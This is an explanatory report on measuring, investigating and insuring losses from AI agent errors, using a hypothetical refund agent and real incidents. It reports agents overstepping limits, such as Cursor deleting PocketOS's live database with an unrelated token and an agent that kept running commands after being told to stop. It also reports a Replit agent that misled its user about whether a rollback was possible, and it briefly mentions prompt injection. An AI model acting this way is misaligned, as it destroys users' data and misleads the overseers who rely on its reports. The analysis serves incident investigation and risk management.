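# Measuring and Pricing Losses from AI Agent Errors

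## Agent losses and the people who need to measure them

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that takes actions through software tools, such as paying a refund, changing a record, deleting a file or sending an email, with little or no human approval of each step. Some of those actions are mistakes that cost money. The methods for measuring such losses, and for deciding who should bear them, mostly come from other fields. Banks have rules for recording losses from failed processes, actuaries estimate how often accidents happen and what they cost, and courts have long divided losses among the people who helped cause them. These methods were developed for human employees and conventional software, and agents differ too much from both for the methods to apply unchanged.

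### What an agent is

Today's agents run on large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text in reply. A model on its own can only write, so a developer turns it into an agent by connecting it to tools. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes tools as software that lets an agent act and change its environment. The agent then works in a loop, which the glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) breaks into gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. An agent that handles refunds might read a customer's complaint, look up the order, send a payment instruction, check that the payment went through and then write to the customer. The agent's *trace* is the time-ordered record of those inputs, messages, tool calls and results.

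There is no agreed point at which a system starts to count as an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents and required four properties of each instead of offering a new definition. Each agent had to make consequential decisions without continuous user input, pursue a high-level goal by breaking it into steps, change things directly through tools, and handle incomplete instructions. The last two matter most for losses. An agent with write access (permission to alter files, records or accounts) can do damage on its own, and an agent that handles incomplete instructions will act even in cases they do not cover.

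*Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) ranks AI systems by how much authority they are given. Chatbots and coding assistants that only produce text are at the lowest level, followed by systems that prepare an action for a person to approve. Next come agents that execute transactions or modify files themselves, then teams of agents, and finally agents that control physical equipment. The same model can appear at any level. It poses a modest risk when it drafts emails that a person reads before sending, and a much larger one when a developer connects it to a payment system. A firm can therefore learn much more about its exposure from a list of what the agent has permission to change than from the model's name.

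### How an agent's error differs from other errors

A chatbot's wrong answer usually costs money only once someone acts on it. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer a refund rule that did not exist, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline to the invented discount. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes a wider pattern in which businesses pay for made-up answers that sound like company rules. Zhu calls the risk from such answers information risk and separates it from action risk, where the system itself executes the decision that causes the loss. A person may notice a chatbot's error before acting on it, but an agent can cause a loss before anyone has reviewed its action.

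In April 2026, a coding agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026). Firms outside the software industry are also exposed. That October, Landymore (2026) wrote in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* that an agent had reportedly deleted the final cut of an entire season of a Swedish reality competition show. Zhu points out that flawed reasoning or an unauthorised action can cause a large loss without a security breach. The damage may also be hard to undo. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that a rollback needs a clearly defined safe state to return to, which may not exist once an agent has done something irreversible. A firm with good backups can restore a database, but it cannot unsend an email and may have to ask a customer to return a mistaken payment.

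Agents differ from conventional software in how their behaviour is determined rather than in their power to act, since conventional software also moves money and deletes records, sometimes on a huge scale. A conventional refund program follows explicit conditions. If none of them covers late delivery, the program never pays a refund for it, and if a programmer has written a condition wrongly, the same input will normally reproduce the fault until somebody fixes it. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, contrast such software, which is typically deterministic and has a bounded purpose, with agents that receive open-ended requests and run on general-purpose models. An agent may handle two near-identical complaints differently, or the same complaint differently on two runs.

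An agent's *instructions*, the rules that the deploying firm gives it, are written in ordinary language, so they can be vague or incomplete. The agent's behaviour can also shift when the company that supplies the model updates it, even if the deploying firm has not changed the instructions. Human employees also misread vague instructions, but as Trout and colleagues note, no update changes the psychology of all a firm's employees at once.

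All this makes the loss harder to measure. An engineer can usually find the faulty line behind an ordinary bug and list every transaction that passed through it. With an agent, someone may have to look at individual cases and judge whether each outcome was wrong.

### The parties and their vocabulary

The *deployer* is the firm that uses an agent in its business. The *agent vendor* builds the agent on someone else's model and sells it to deployers, and the *model provider* supplies the model. According to Smith's *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), the deployer in the nine-second deletion was a startup called PocketOS, and the agent was Cursor, running on Claude Opus, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The roles are easy to confuse. The summary of Mallett's report describes Cursor as operated by Anthropic, whereas Trout and colleagues list it among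 the companies that build agents on top of such models. The distinction matters because a deployer trying to recover money may have different contracts with the vendor and the provider, or no contract with one of them. Sometimes one company fills two roles. Anthropic sells its own agent, Claude Code, and a deployer with enough engineers may build its agent in-house.

Two further parties are the *customer*, who deals with the deployer and may lose or gain from an error, and the *insurer*, which promises to pay for certain losses in return for a *premium*. A loss to the deployer, such as a destroyed database, is a *first-party loss*. A loss to someone else, for which the deployer may be liable, is a *third-party loss*. One mistake can cause both, as when an agent deletes records the deployer keeps for its clients.

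Accountants and actuaries count losses by *loss event*, which is one occurrence, or a group of occurrences with one cause, that costs money. Its *gross loss* is the cost before recoveries, and its *net loss* is the cost after them. Forecasters have to estimate the *frequency* of loss events (how many occur in a period) and their *severity* (how much each one costs). Multiplying average frequency by average severity gives an expected loss, but an average can hide a rare disaster, so forecasters look at the bad outcomes separately. One common measure is conditional value at risk, or *CVaR*, the average loss in a given share of the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. If a firm simulates 100 equally likely versions of next year, that is the average loss in the five most expensive.

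Under an insurance contract, or *policy*, the insured firm bears the first part of each loss, the *deductible*, and the insurer pays the rest up to a *limit*. The limit commonly caps the total for a year and sometimes the payment on each claim as well. Cover for AI losses is *affirmative* if the policy names them as covered, *excluded* if it rules them out, and *silent* if it does not mention them. With silent cover, the insurer may owe money for a risk it never priced. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was silent as of March 2026, though the lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and stands to gain if affirmative cover replaces silent cover.

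Insurers depend on most of their customers not having accidents at the same time. *Accumulation risk* is the chance that one cause produces losses at many insured firms at once, and agents create a good deal of it. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied relied on three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. A faulty update to one of them could cause losses at many firms in the same week.

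### The refund case

Refunds are a useful example partly because they are routine. Trout and colleagues class improper refunds, along with deleted code and leaked customer data, as everyday losses that a working AI insurance market should handle. Agents already issue refunds. *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now* (Wheatley, 2026) describes a customer-service agent from Amazon Web Services that verifies an order, confirms that the wrong item arrived and issues the refund itself. It passes the case to a person only if the refund exceeds the company's pre-approved limit or the case needs human judgement.

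Suppose a retailer has an agent that handles 200,000 refund cases a year. The retailer has instructed it to refund damaged goods in full and to "use judgement" for valued customers, but the instructions do not mention late delivery. After a model update, the agent pays 1,000 full refunds for late deliveries in one week, at $80 each, for a total of $80,000.

The retailer is the deployer, and it paid the money from its own account to customers, who benefited, so any loss is first-party. If the update caused all 1,000 payments, they make up a single loss event. A ceiling on individual refunds, like the one in the Amazon product, would have caught none of these small payments unless the retailer had set it below $80.

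It is unclear whether the payments were errors. Some of the recipients may have been valued customers. A human clerk with the same instructions might have refunded some of them too, or offered a voucher, or asked a supervisor. The retailer may be sure it never meant to compensate customers for late delivery, but it did not write that down.

### Four uses of a loss figure

Suppose four people ask what the week cost. The accountant wants to know what has already been lost, and needs to record the date, the amount and any later recoveries so that the books show both the gross and the net loss. The accountant doesn't need to predict whether a similar loss will happen again.

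A claims handler, whom insurers often call a claims adjuster, investigates a claim and works out what the contract covers. It may cover none of a real loss. For example, the policy might cover only security breaches, or it might require the retailer to show that the agent departed from its instructions, which would be hard if the instructions don't mention late delivery. If the policy does cover the loss, the insurer subtracts the deductible before paying.

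For the insurer setting next year's premium, the bad week is only one observation, and it may be out of date. By then the provider may have corrected the model, the retailer may have rewritten its instructions, or the agent may be doing different work. Trout and colleagues argue that agents change too quickly for forecasts based only on past losses, and point out that the length of the tasks agents can complete without human help has been doubling roughly every four months. Unlike the retailer, the insurer also worries about whether the same update affected other firms it insures.

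The manager has to decide whether to keep using the agent. The $80,000 counts against it, but the agent also handled the rest of the year's cases, and any replacement would have its own costs and error rate too. A manager who looks only at the bad week is in effect comparing the agent with a refund desk that never makes mistakes, when human staff also wrongly approve some refunds and deny others.

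Each of these figures depends on a *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened had one stated thing been different. The right counterfactual depends on how the figure will be used, so the four can reach different amounts without any of them miscalculating. A figure made for one purpose can mislead when used for another. If the insurer rejects the claim, the retailer's loss is unchanged. If the insurer pays generously, a manager who sees only the loss net of the payout may keep an agent that costs more than it saves, at least until the premium goes up.

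## Reconstructing what the agent did

Someone has to establish what the refund agent did that week before the loss can be calculated. The retailer starts with little more than a bank statement showing 1,000 payments of $80. The model update may explain them, but so might a change to the instructions, a faulty feed of delivery dates, or a group of fraudsters submitting the same complaint. Each explanation would mean a different list of affected payments and a different party to ask for the money.

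No error message narrows the choice. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can fail silently after an early bad decision, with the consequences appearing many steps later. The refund agent looked up orders, sent payments and wrote polite emails, and each step worked technically.

### The order of the investigation

The first step is to stop the agent, preferably by revoking its credentials, which works regardless of what the model outputs next. Telling it to stop is less reliable. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, describes an earlier case in which a user of the coding agent Cursor typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands.

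Trout and colleagues note that cyber insurers already run round-the-clock hotlines and keep lawyers, forensic firms and publicists under contract, and expect much of this to carry over to incidents involving AI agents. But lawyers and publicists can't diagnose an agent's failure while it is still happening, isolate the agent or return it to a safe state, and install a workaround. Trout and colleagues want insurers to line up technical firms for this work in advance, though they concede that the specialism barely exists yet.

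Next, the investigator preserves the evidence, because repairs can destroy it. An engineer who rewrites the refund instructions and restarts the agent may overwrite the only copy of the instructions that applied when the error occurred. Before fixing anything, the retailer should copy the traces, the instructions, the configuration and the state of the order database, and ask the agent vendor and the model provider to keep their own records. It should also save any web page the agent read. Trout and colleagues point out that text on someone else's page can divert an agent (attackers sometimes plant instructions there, which is called prompt injection), and that the page may have changed or vanished by the time anyone looks.

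Once the evidence is secure, the investigator puts the events from every system on a single timeline. The agent's trace shows what it tried to do, and the payment processor's records show what money moved. Where the two differ about a payment, the processor's record is better evidence because the agent did not write it. The order of events can also rule out some explanations. For example, if the agent paid before it looked up the delivery date, it cannot have based the payment on that lookup.

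The next task is to find the step that went wrong, which is often not the step where the money left. Suppose that in a typical trace from the bad week, the agent reads a complaint about lateness, finds that the parcel arrived undamaged but four days late, and retrieves the refund instructions. It then writes that the customer seems valued and deserves a refund, pays $80 and sends an email. The loss occurs when the agent pays, but the error came earlier, when the agent called the customer valued and decided to give a refund. If the order database had wrongly listed the parcel as damaged, the error would have started with the lookup, and the agent would have followed its instructions correctly.

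### What the log has to contain

An investigator can only use what somebody recorded at the time. Trout and colleagues describe how good logs let a claims adjuster compare what the firm did with what it had said it would do. The adjuster otherwise has to judge an opaque failure from the policyholder's account.

| What to log | What it proves | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version, for every call | Which model made the decision, and when it changed | Whether the refunds began before or after the update |
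| System prompt (the standing text the model receives before each request) | How the vendor or deployer configured the agent | Whether the vendor changed its wording that week |
| Deployer's instructions, with dates | Which rules applied at the time | That the rules did not mention late delivery |
| Full text the model received at each step | What the model had available when it decided | Whether the refund rules were in front of it |
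| Tool calls, with arguments and results | What the agent did and what came back | The order number, the $80 and the processor's confirmation |
| Copies of retrieved documents and web pages | What outside material could have influenced the decision | Whether an old returns page promised refunds for lateness |
| Permissions, and who granted them | What the agent was able to do | Whether it could pay $80 unaided |
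| Approvals, with what the approver saw | Whether a person reviewed the action, and on what information | Whether a supervisor waved the payments through |

Firms can easily overlook the text the model received because they assume the transcript covers it. On long tasks, agents often replace older parts of their history with a summary to fit within what the model can read at once. Someone reading the full transcript afterwards may therefore see an instruction that the model no longer had.

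The deployer may not hold all of these records. Trout and colleagues list what model providers and cloud companies could supply about their business customers, including the model version in use, the sequence of tool calls, the frequency of high-impact actions such as payments, and whether checkpoints for human approval trigger as intended. A retailer that buys its agent from a vendor would benefit from a contract that specifies who keeps which logs, for how long, and who may see them. Full logs contain customers' personal data and cost money to store. Trout and colleagues expect few claims to be large enough to justify the most thorough analysis, but want the data to be available for those that are.

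### The PocketOS deletion

The deletion of PocketOS's database is unusually well documented because both PocketOS and its hosting company published accounts. Each had a reason to stress the other's failings, so the points they agree on are the most useful.

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, the date in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry, Cursor was working on a routine task for the company in a staging environment, a test copy of a system. According to Crane, the agent hit a mismatch in login credentials and set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company. It needed an API token, a kind of password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent Railway a single command to delete the volume, which held the live database that PocketOS's customers depended on.

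There is little doubt about that command, because Crane printed it and so did Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

The two accounts agree less about permissions. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He wrote that Railway never warned him it could also delete volumes, and that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations or environments. Plushcap's summary of Abdelwahab's post describes the token as account-scoped and mentions a need to help users choose the right scope, which suggests that users had some narrower option. The screen Crane saw when he created the token, and Railway's record of the choice he made there, would probably show how far the accounts conflict. A log of permissions should therefore include who granted them and how.

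The backups disappeared with the database because Railway stored them on the same volume, as its documentation disclosed. The deletion was also immediate. Railway told customers, in an explanation quoted by Tom's Hardware, that they had 48 hours to reverse a deletion made through its dashboard, but that a delete command sent by software took effect at once. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer other than PocketOS who had lost a volume on 13 April learned from an employee that the dashboard's grace period did not apply to software commands.

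Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. Crane spent the Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while customers waited at the counters for cars.

Railway recovered the data. Both Crane and Railway had confirmed the restoration by 30 April, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). A reply in another forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, explains that Railway had kept a snapshot for infrastructure-level events of this kind. Railway also changed its software so that every deletion now has the 48-hour delay.

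The recovery greatly reduced the loss. On 25 April a claims handler would have counted three months of missing records. A week later, the remaining loss was mostly the interruption, the emergency work and the job of reconciling the rebuilt records with the restored ones. Crane's post predates the recovery, but people still repeat it as the final account. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) omits the recovery and lists the three-month-old copy among the losses, although PocketOS restored its service from that copy. An actuary who collected loss data from retellings like this one would overstate the severity.

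### What an agent's "confession" is worth

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain its action. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and had broken its rules. Crane presented this as a written confession, and Infosecurity Magazine repeats that the agent "confessed".

An agent's own explanation of its actions is weak evidence. When someone asks a language model why it did something, the model writes new text from the question and whatever history it still has. It doesn't consult a stored record of the computation that led to the action. Its explanation may be correct, as an outsider's might be after reading the same transcript. But an accusing question makes an apology more likely, and the model can write a convincing one whether or not it fits the facts.

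Parts of such a reply are still worth checking. The trace can show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation before deleting the volume, and the configuration files can show whether the rules it cited existed. The rule that the PocketOS agent quoted forbade destructive commands in git, a tool that programmers use to track versions of code. The agent had sent its command to a hosting company, so it "confessed" to a breach that occurred only if the rule is read broadly. Its statement that it had "guessed" is harder to check, because a trace may contain nothing to confirm or refute it.

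The Replit deletion of July 2025 gives a stronger reason for caution. An agent from the coding company Replit deleted the software investor Jason Lemkin's database during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent admitted running unauthorised commands and "panicking" when its queries came back empty. It also told Lemkin at first that a rollback would not work, which appears to have misled him about whether he could recover the data. An investigator who trusted the agent because it sounded candid about its fault could have badly misjudged the size of the loss. The conversation is good evidence of what the agent wrote, but it doesn't establish that anything like panic caused the deletion.

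There is less evidence in the OpenClaw case. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, and in early 2026 it deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Li writes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that reconstructing what the agent did and why was not straightforward, because the audit trail was thin and the agent's behaviour varies from run to run. With software like this, there may be no vendor with a second copy of the trace.

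### Running the case again

If the agent's explanation can't be trusted, investigators can give it the same case again and watch what it does. The retailer would do this in a *sandbox*, a sealed copy of its systems where the agent can issue refunds without paying anyone. A single rerun proves little, because a language model normally picks each word partly at random. If the agent would refund a given customer in seven runs out of ten, one rerun has a 30% chance of producing no refund and making the agent appear not to be at fault. Investigators therefore need many reruns to estimate how often the agent would issue the refund.

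The conditions the agent worked under may also no longer exist. A provider can update or retire a model it hosts, and outside web pages can change. A retailer that investigates in June may be unable to run the model that issued the refunds in March.

Even a perfect copy of the deployer's own systems may not be enough to reconstruct what the agent did. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved and restored 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They used a fixed series of actions in place of a language model, so only the environment could cause differences. The restored states were byte-for-byte identical to the saved ones, but their behaviour differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The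 snapshot had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every restored run matched the original.

The five restored copies of each state matched one another every time, so someone who compared the replays only with each other would have concluded that the method worked. The final scores also stayed the same throughout, so a check on outcomes alone would have missed the problem. The experiment cannot show whether such differences would change the behaviour of an agent that uses a real model.

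Pakhomov and Nijkamp draw a practical standard from this. An investigator who suspects that part of an agent's history caused its behaviour should restore the state just before the behaviour, change only that part, and let the agent continue. If the retailer suspects a "valued customer" tag, for example, it could run one late-delivery case 20 times with the tag and 20 times without it. If the agent paid in 18 runs with the tag and 3 without, the tag very probably affected its decision. The investigator should first confirm that unedited reruns match the original step for step or, where randomness makes that impossible, in how often each outcome occurs. Step-for-step agreement may be impossible for models on a provider's computers, as it was on the one route the researchers tried.

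If an investigator removes an agent's mistake from the history but leaves its effects in place, such as an order marked as refunded, the result is a situation that never existed. The investigator has to correct both the history and the effects, or go back to a point before the mistake.

### Automatic failure attribution

Reading traces is slow, and the refund case alone has 1,000 of them. Researchers have therefore tried using language models to read them, and measure progress mainly on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. For each run, human experts marked the responsible agent and the *decisive step*, which *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines as the earliest erroneous step whose correction would have made the run succeed. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings, and a second agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* when comparing that table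 with another. A later step then reported five films in common when there were six. The decisive step is the comparison, even though the wrong answer appears at the end.

The definition depends on what a correction would have done, but a model that reads a finished transcript only estimates this and never tests it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that reading alone cannot distinguish the cause of a failure from something that happened alongside it.

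Early results were poor. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), the original Who&When study reported finding the exact failing step in 25.5% of runs in one part of the benchmark and 8.8% in the other. *AgenTracer* then showed that specialised training helps, as its small model beat much larger commercial ones by up to 18.18%. General-purpose models have also improved. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) simply asked recent models for the failing step. Claude Opus 5 found it in 50.8% of the shorter runs, which average 9 steps, and in 35.7% of the longer ones, which average 29. It named the right agent in 66.7% of the shorter runs and 82.1% of the longer ones.

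The best overall result comes from DeFA, a method by Deng and colleagues that maps how each step used the results of earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. It identified the right agent in 72.3% of runs and the exact step in 52.7%. The same underlying model scored 62.5% and 17.9% when it was just shown the whole transcript and asked. Only the step score matters for the retailer, because its only agent made the payment.

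Scores look much better on a newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro*. To build it, researchers replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly and then inserted one error. *ReCast* (2026) explains that they kept only the runs in which the error turned success into failure, so they know where each failure began. The benchmark contains 12,326 such runs. On a sample of 300, DeFA found the exact step where the failure began in 80.3% of runs.

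Accuracy on real incidents is likely to be lower than 80%. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) built a simple word-based classifier that judged each step without seeing the others. In one part of *Who&When Pro*, it found the inserted error in all 311 runs, which means that the errors carried traces of how they had been inserted. Models trained on the same runs scored nearly 100%, then lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning text after the error. On 55 failures from a different benchmark that agents had produced on their own, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each found the first faulty step 54.5% of the time.

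There may be no single right answer about which step caused a failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had three experts independently mark the failing steps in 289 runs, and the experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, for example, while another would accept an agent that began by writing code. The paper argues that models score poorly partly because benchmarks accept only one answer. It ranks steps by how many experts blamed them, which would also suit a claims file, since a step that every expert blames is much harder to dispute than one they disagree about.

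Errors that conflict with an earlier step in the run are easier to find than errors that conflict with the task. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) examined 400 failed runs on a benchmark of customer-service conversations. The decisive error conflicted with something earlier in the run in 46.3% of them and with the task in 52.4%. A reader can find the first kind by comparing steps, as when an agent refunds an item it has just found to be undamaged. To find the second kind, the reader has to know what the task required, which the retailer's instructions leave open.

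### How accurate a contested claim needs the answer to be

Civil courts generally ask whether a fact is more likely than not. The tool's benchmark scores are respectable for picking one step out of dozens, but they don't show that it is right more often than wrong. By the usual rough calculation, a score of 52.7% on 184 runs is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 46% to 60%, and a score of 54.5% on 55 natural failures with anything from 41% to 68%. A benchmark average is also a poor guide to the tool's accuracy on a particular refund agent, whose failures may be easier or harder than the ones in the test.

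How accurate a tool must be before an insurer should rely on it depends on the money at stake. Suppose a careful human investigation of the $80,000 refund claim would cost $4,000 and reach the right answer. A tool that is 80% accurate would put the loss on the wrong party one time in five, for an expected error of $16,000, so the investigation is well worth its price. The tool would have to be right more than 95% of the time, on natural failures of this kind, for the expected error to fall below $4,000. For a $500 claim, the expected error at 80% accuracy is only $100, and hardly any human investigation costs less than that. In large disputes, current tools are best used to suggest which steps people should read first.

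The retailer doesn't need people to read all 1,000 traces either. Suppose investigators draw 60 at random, and in every one the agent treats lateness as a reason to use its "judgement" in the customer's favour. If 50 or more of the 1,000 payments didn't follow this pattern, a random sample of 60 would miss all of them less than 5% of the time. The retailer can therefore say with about 95% confidence that more than 950 payments, worth over $76,000, follow the pattern. It still has to show that the update produced the pattern.

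### From the failing step to its causes

Finding the step where the agent went wrong doesn't explain why it did. Trout and colleagues recommend that incident reports cover three levels. *System factors* are properties of the agent, such as the model's training data, its design and the software around it. *Contextual factors* are the outside conditions and inputs that set off the incident. *Cognitive errors* are the agent's mistakes in observing, reasoning or carrying out an action. If a report records only that "the chatbot hallucinated", readers can't tell whether the cause was a badly written system prompt or a malicious web page, which need different remedies.

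At PocketOS, the cognitive error was deleting a volume without checking what it held, and the context was the mismatched credentials and the stray token. If the system includes the hosting service the agent could access, the system factors were a powerful token, a delete command with no delay, and backups stored beside the data. In the refund case, the system factors might be the updated model and the phrase "use judgement", and the context might be a week of unusually late deliveries. The cognitive error, if it was one, was treating an ordinary customer whose delivery was late as a valued one.

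Trout and colleagues propose that, after reconstructing the incident from the logs, investigators look for root causes at all three levels. To learn whether the fault was in the provider's model or in what others built around it, investigators may rerun the prompts on the bare model, check any extra training data the vendor used, review the documents the agent retrieved, and see whether the system prompt put unusual pressure on the model. The answer can determine whether a claim is paid, because some policies may exclude losses that begin in the provider's model.

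In principle, investigators could also look inside the model. Zheng and colleagues tried this with small open models, training simple classifiers on the models' internal activity as they read failed runs. For one Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, a classifier found the failing step in 47.6% of the shorter runs, while the model's own answers were correct in at most 14.3%. A model's internal activity can evidently contain much more information about a failure than its answers do. But Trout and colleagues doubt that such methods will be practical for claims soon. Researchers disagree about how reliable the methods are, and providers are reluctant to give outsiders the necessary access.

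The last part of the inquiry examines whether and how people contributed to the failure. Trout and colleagues take aviation as the model, where investigators examine the maintenance schedules, training and communication that allowed a technical failure. For the retailer, this means asking whether anyone tested the updated model on late deliveries before it went live, whether an alert should have sounded after the first hundred refunds, and whether staff had stopped checking the agent because it was usually right.

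A firm may not want those answers in writing. Trout and colleagues report that in cyber insurance, firms and insurers sometimes conceal forensic findings because they fear creating evidence of negligence. They propose that insurers encourage or require a structured report before settling a major claim, which would give the retailer a reason to finish the inquiry even if the findings were embarrassing.

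## Deciding whether the action was an error

Suppose the investigation shows that, after the update, the retailer's agent began treating lateness as a reason to use its "judgement" in the customer's favour. The retailer still doesn't know how many of the 1,000 refunds were wrong, because an error is a departure from some standard and the trace doesn't contain one.

A costly action isn't always an error. A customer might send a convincing but fake photograph of a smashed lamp and get an $80 refund from the agent. The retailer loses $80, but a careful clerk would have paid too. An agent can also be careless without causing a loss, for example by refunding a lamp without looking up the order or asking for evidence when the lamp really was broken. A retailer that counts every payment it regrets as an error will overstate the agent's error rate, and may blame a vendor whose product did what the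 retailer had asked.

### Silent, vague and contradictory instructions

*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) identifies 17 loopholes, places where an agent's rules could let a competent agent justify more than one action. The rules came from τ²-bench, a test in which agents serve the simulated customers of an airline and a retailer. Cao sorted the loopholes into five kinds. Rules may not address a situation at all, as the retailer's don't address late delivery. They may cover a topic but omit an edge case, such as goods with a scratch on the box. Two clear rules may contradict each other. A rule may depend on an undefined term, like "valued customer". Two permitted steps may also have a questionable result when combined. For example, the airline's customers can't change its cheapest tickets, but they may upgrade them and then change them.

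Three models attempted each of the 50 airline tasks four times. They succeeded in 37% of attempts on the seven tasks that depended on a loophole in the rules, compared with 51% on the rest. GPT-5 did best of the three on the other tasks, but its success rate fell the most on these seven, by about 32 percentage points. Cao argues that if the seven tasks were simply harder, the strongest model's success rate should have fallen the least. Seven tasks is a small sample, but the models' results on them also varied more from one attempt to the next, as one would expect if the rules left the answer open. The shop's rules also had two loopholes, but neither affected any score because the shop's software blocked the doubtful actions.

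Careful readers can disagree about what a rule allows, as they did over one airline rule in a benchmark. The rule lets the agent offer compensation to a customer who complains about a delay and wants to change or cancel the booking, once the agent has made the change or cancellation. It doesn't mention customers who complain but keep their booking, yet the benchmark's answer key had the agent compensate them. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) called that answer wrong because the rule requires a change or cancellation first. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) kept the answer and treated the rule as a badly drafted version of what the airline wanted. Cao considers both readings defensible. The models' actions were mostly consistent with *SABER*'s reading, and only one of 24 attempts at two tasks of this kind matched the answer key.

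Choi and colleagues distinguish two failures that look alike on a bank statement. In an *execution failure*, the agent breaks the written rules. In an *alignment failure*, as they use the term, the agent follows the written rules, but those rules don't express what the organisation required. The retailer would fix an execution failure by changing the agent, and an alignment failure by rewriting the agent's instructions. It has a much weaker complaint against the vendor for an alignment failure.

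### Four standards

The strictest standard is whether the agent followed the literal text of its instructions. That text was written before the loss, so neither side can adjust it afterwards, and it is fair to hold a vendor to text it was given. But this standard can't settle cases the instructions don't cover, and it can lead to absurd results. For example, under the instruction "Refund damaged goods in full", it would not be an error to refund a customer who admits dropping a vase.

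A second test is whether the agent stayed within the authority delegated to it by its *principal*, the firm it acts for. This is often easy to check, because firms tend to write down spending limits and job descriptions. But authority is different from technical permission. The token that the PocketOS agent found could delete a storage volume, but nobody had given the agent the job of deleting volumes. Courts and insurers have their own tests of authority, which may not match the deployer's. The test also doesn't catch errors within the agent's authority, which may include refunding every customer who writes in.

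The retailer could instead compare the agent with a competent employee who had the same instructions and information. Cao uses a version of this test, asking whether a competent human agent could defensibly have made the same decision. The test uses ordinary practice to fill gaps in the instructions, and it doesn't demand perfection. It is somewhat unfair to the agent, because employees have unwritten knowledge of the firm and can ask a supervisor. It can also be too lenient if reviewers judge refunds one at a time. A clerk might defensibly refund one late parcel, but by the fortieth that day a good clerk would have told somebody about the problem.

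The last standard is what the principal would have approved if asked. Of the four, it is the closest to what the retailer, whose money is at stake, cares about. But the answer usually comes after the loss, from someone with a reason to say no. Evidence from before the loss is better, such as supervisors' earlier decisions on late parcels. If managers saw refunds for late parcels in January and let them pass, their objection in March is less convincing.

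The standards often disagree. In the table, the agent may pay up to $500 without a supervisor.

| Refund | Letter of the instructions | Delegated authority | Competent employee | Principal, if asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 to a customer of ten years, parcel four days late | Proper: "use judgement" applies | Within it | Arguable: a voucher might have been enough | Probably refused |
| $80 to a first-time customer, parcel four days late | Silent | Within it | Wrong | Refused |
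| $80 for a vase the customer admits dropping | Proper: the vase is damaged | Within it | Wrong | Refused |
| $900 for a television that arrived smashed | Proper | Exceeded | Wrong: should have asked first | Approved |

Which standard to use depends on what the answer is for. The letter of the instructions suits a complaint that the vendor's product ignored them, and the principal's wishes suit rewriting them. For counting bad refunds, the competent-employee standard is probably the best of the four, because reviewers can apply it to cases the instructions don't cover without relying on what the retailer, after losing the money, says it wanted. The retailer might ask reviewers, "Could a competent refund clerk, with these instructions and the information in this trace, defensibly have paid this refund?"

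### What knowing the outcome does to a reviewer

The retailer should write that question down before anyone examines the losses, because people judge events differently once they know the outcome. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints the classic demonstration from 1975. Students read about 150 words describing an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Some weren't told the outcome. Others were told that one of the four had happened, which was false for most of them.

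Fischhoff made 24 comparisons between the two kinds of reader across six versions of the experiment. In all 24, readers who had been told of an outcome rated it more likely, by 10.8 percentage points on average. In one version, readers who weren't told an outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, and readers told of a British victory gave it 57.2%. When Fischhoff told a new group the outcome but asked them to answer as if they didn't know it, the average gap shrank only slightly, to 9.2 points.

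Attempts to replicate the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success in 2021, with 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. It also lists failures in 2024 and 2025.

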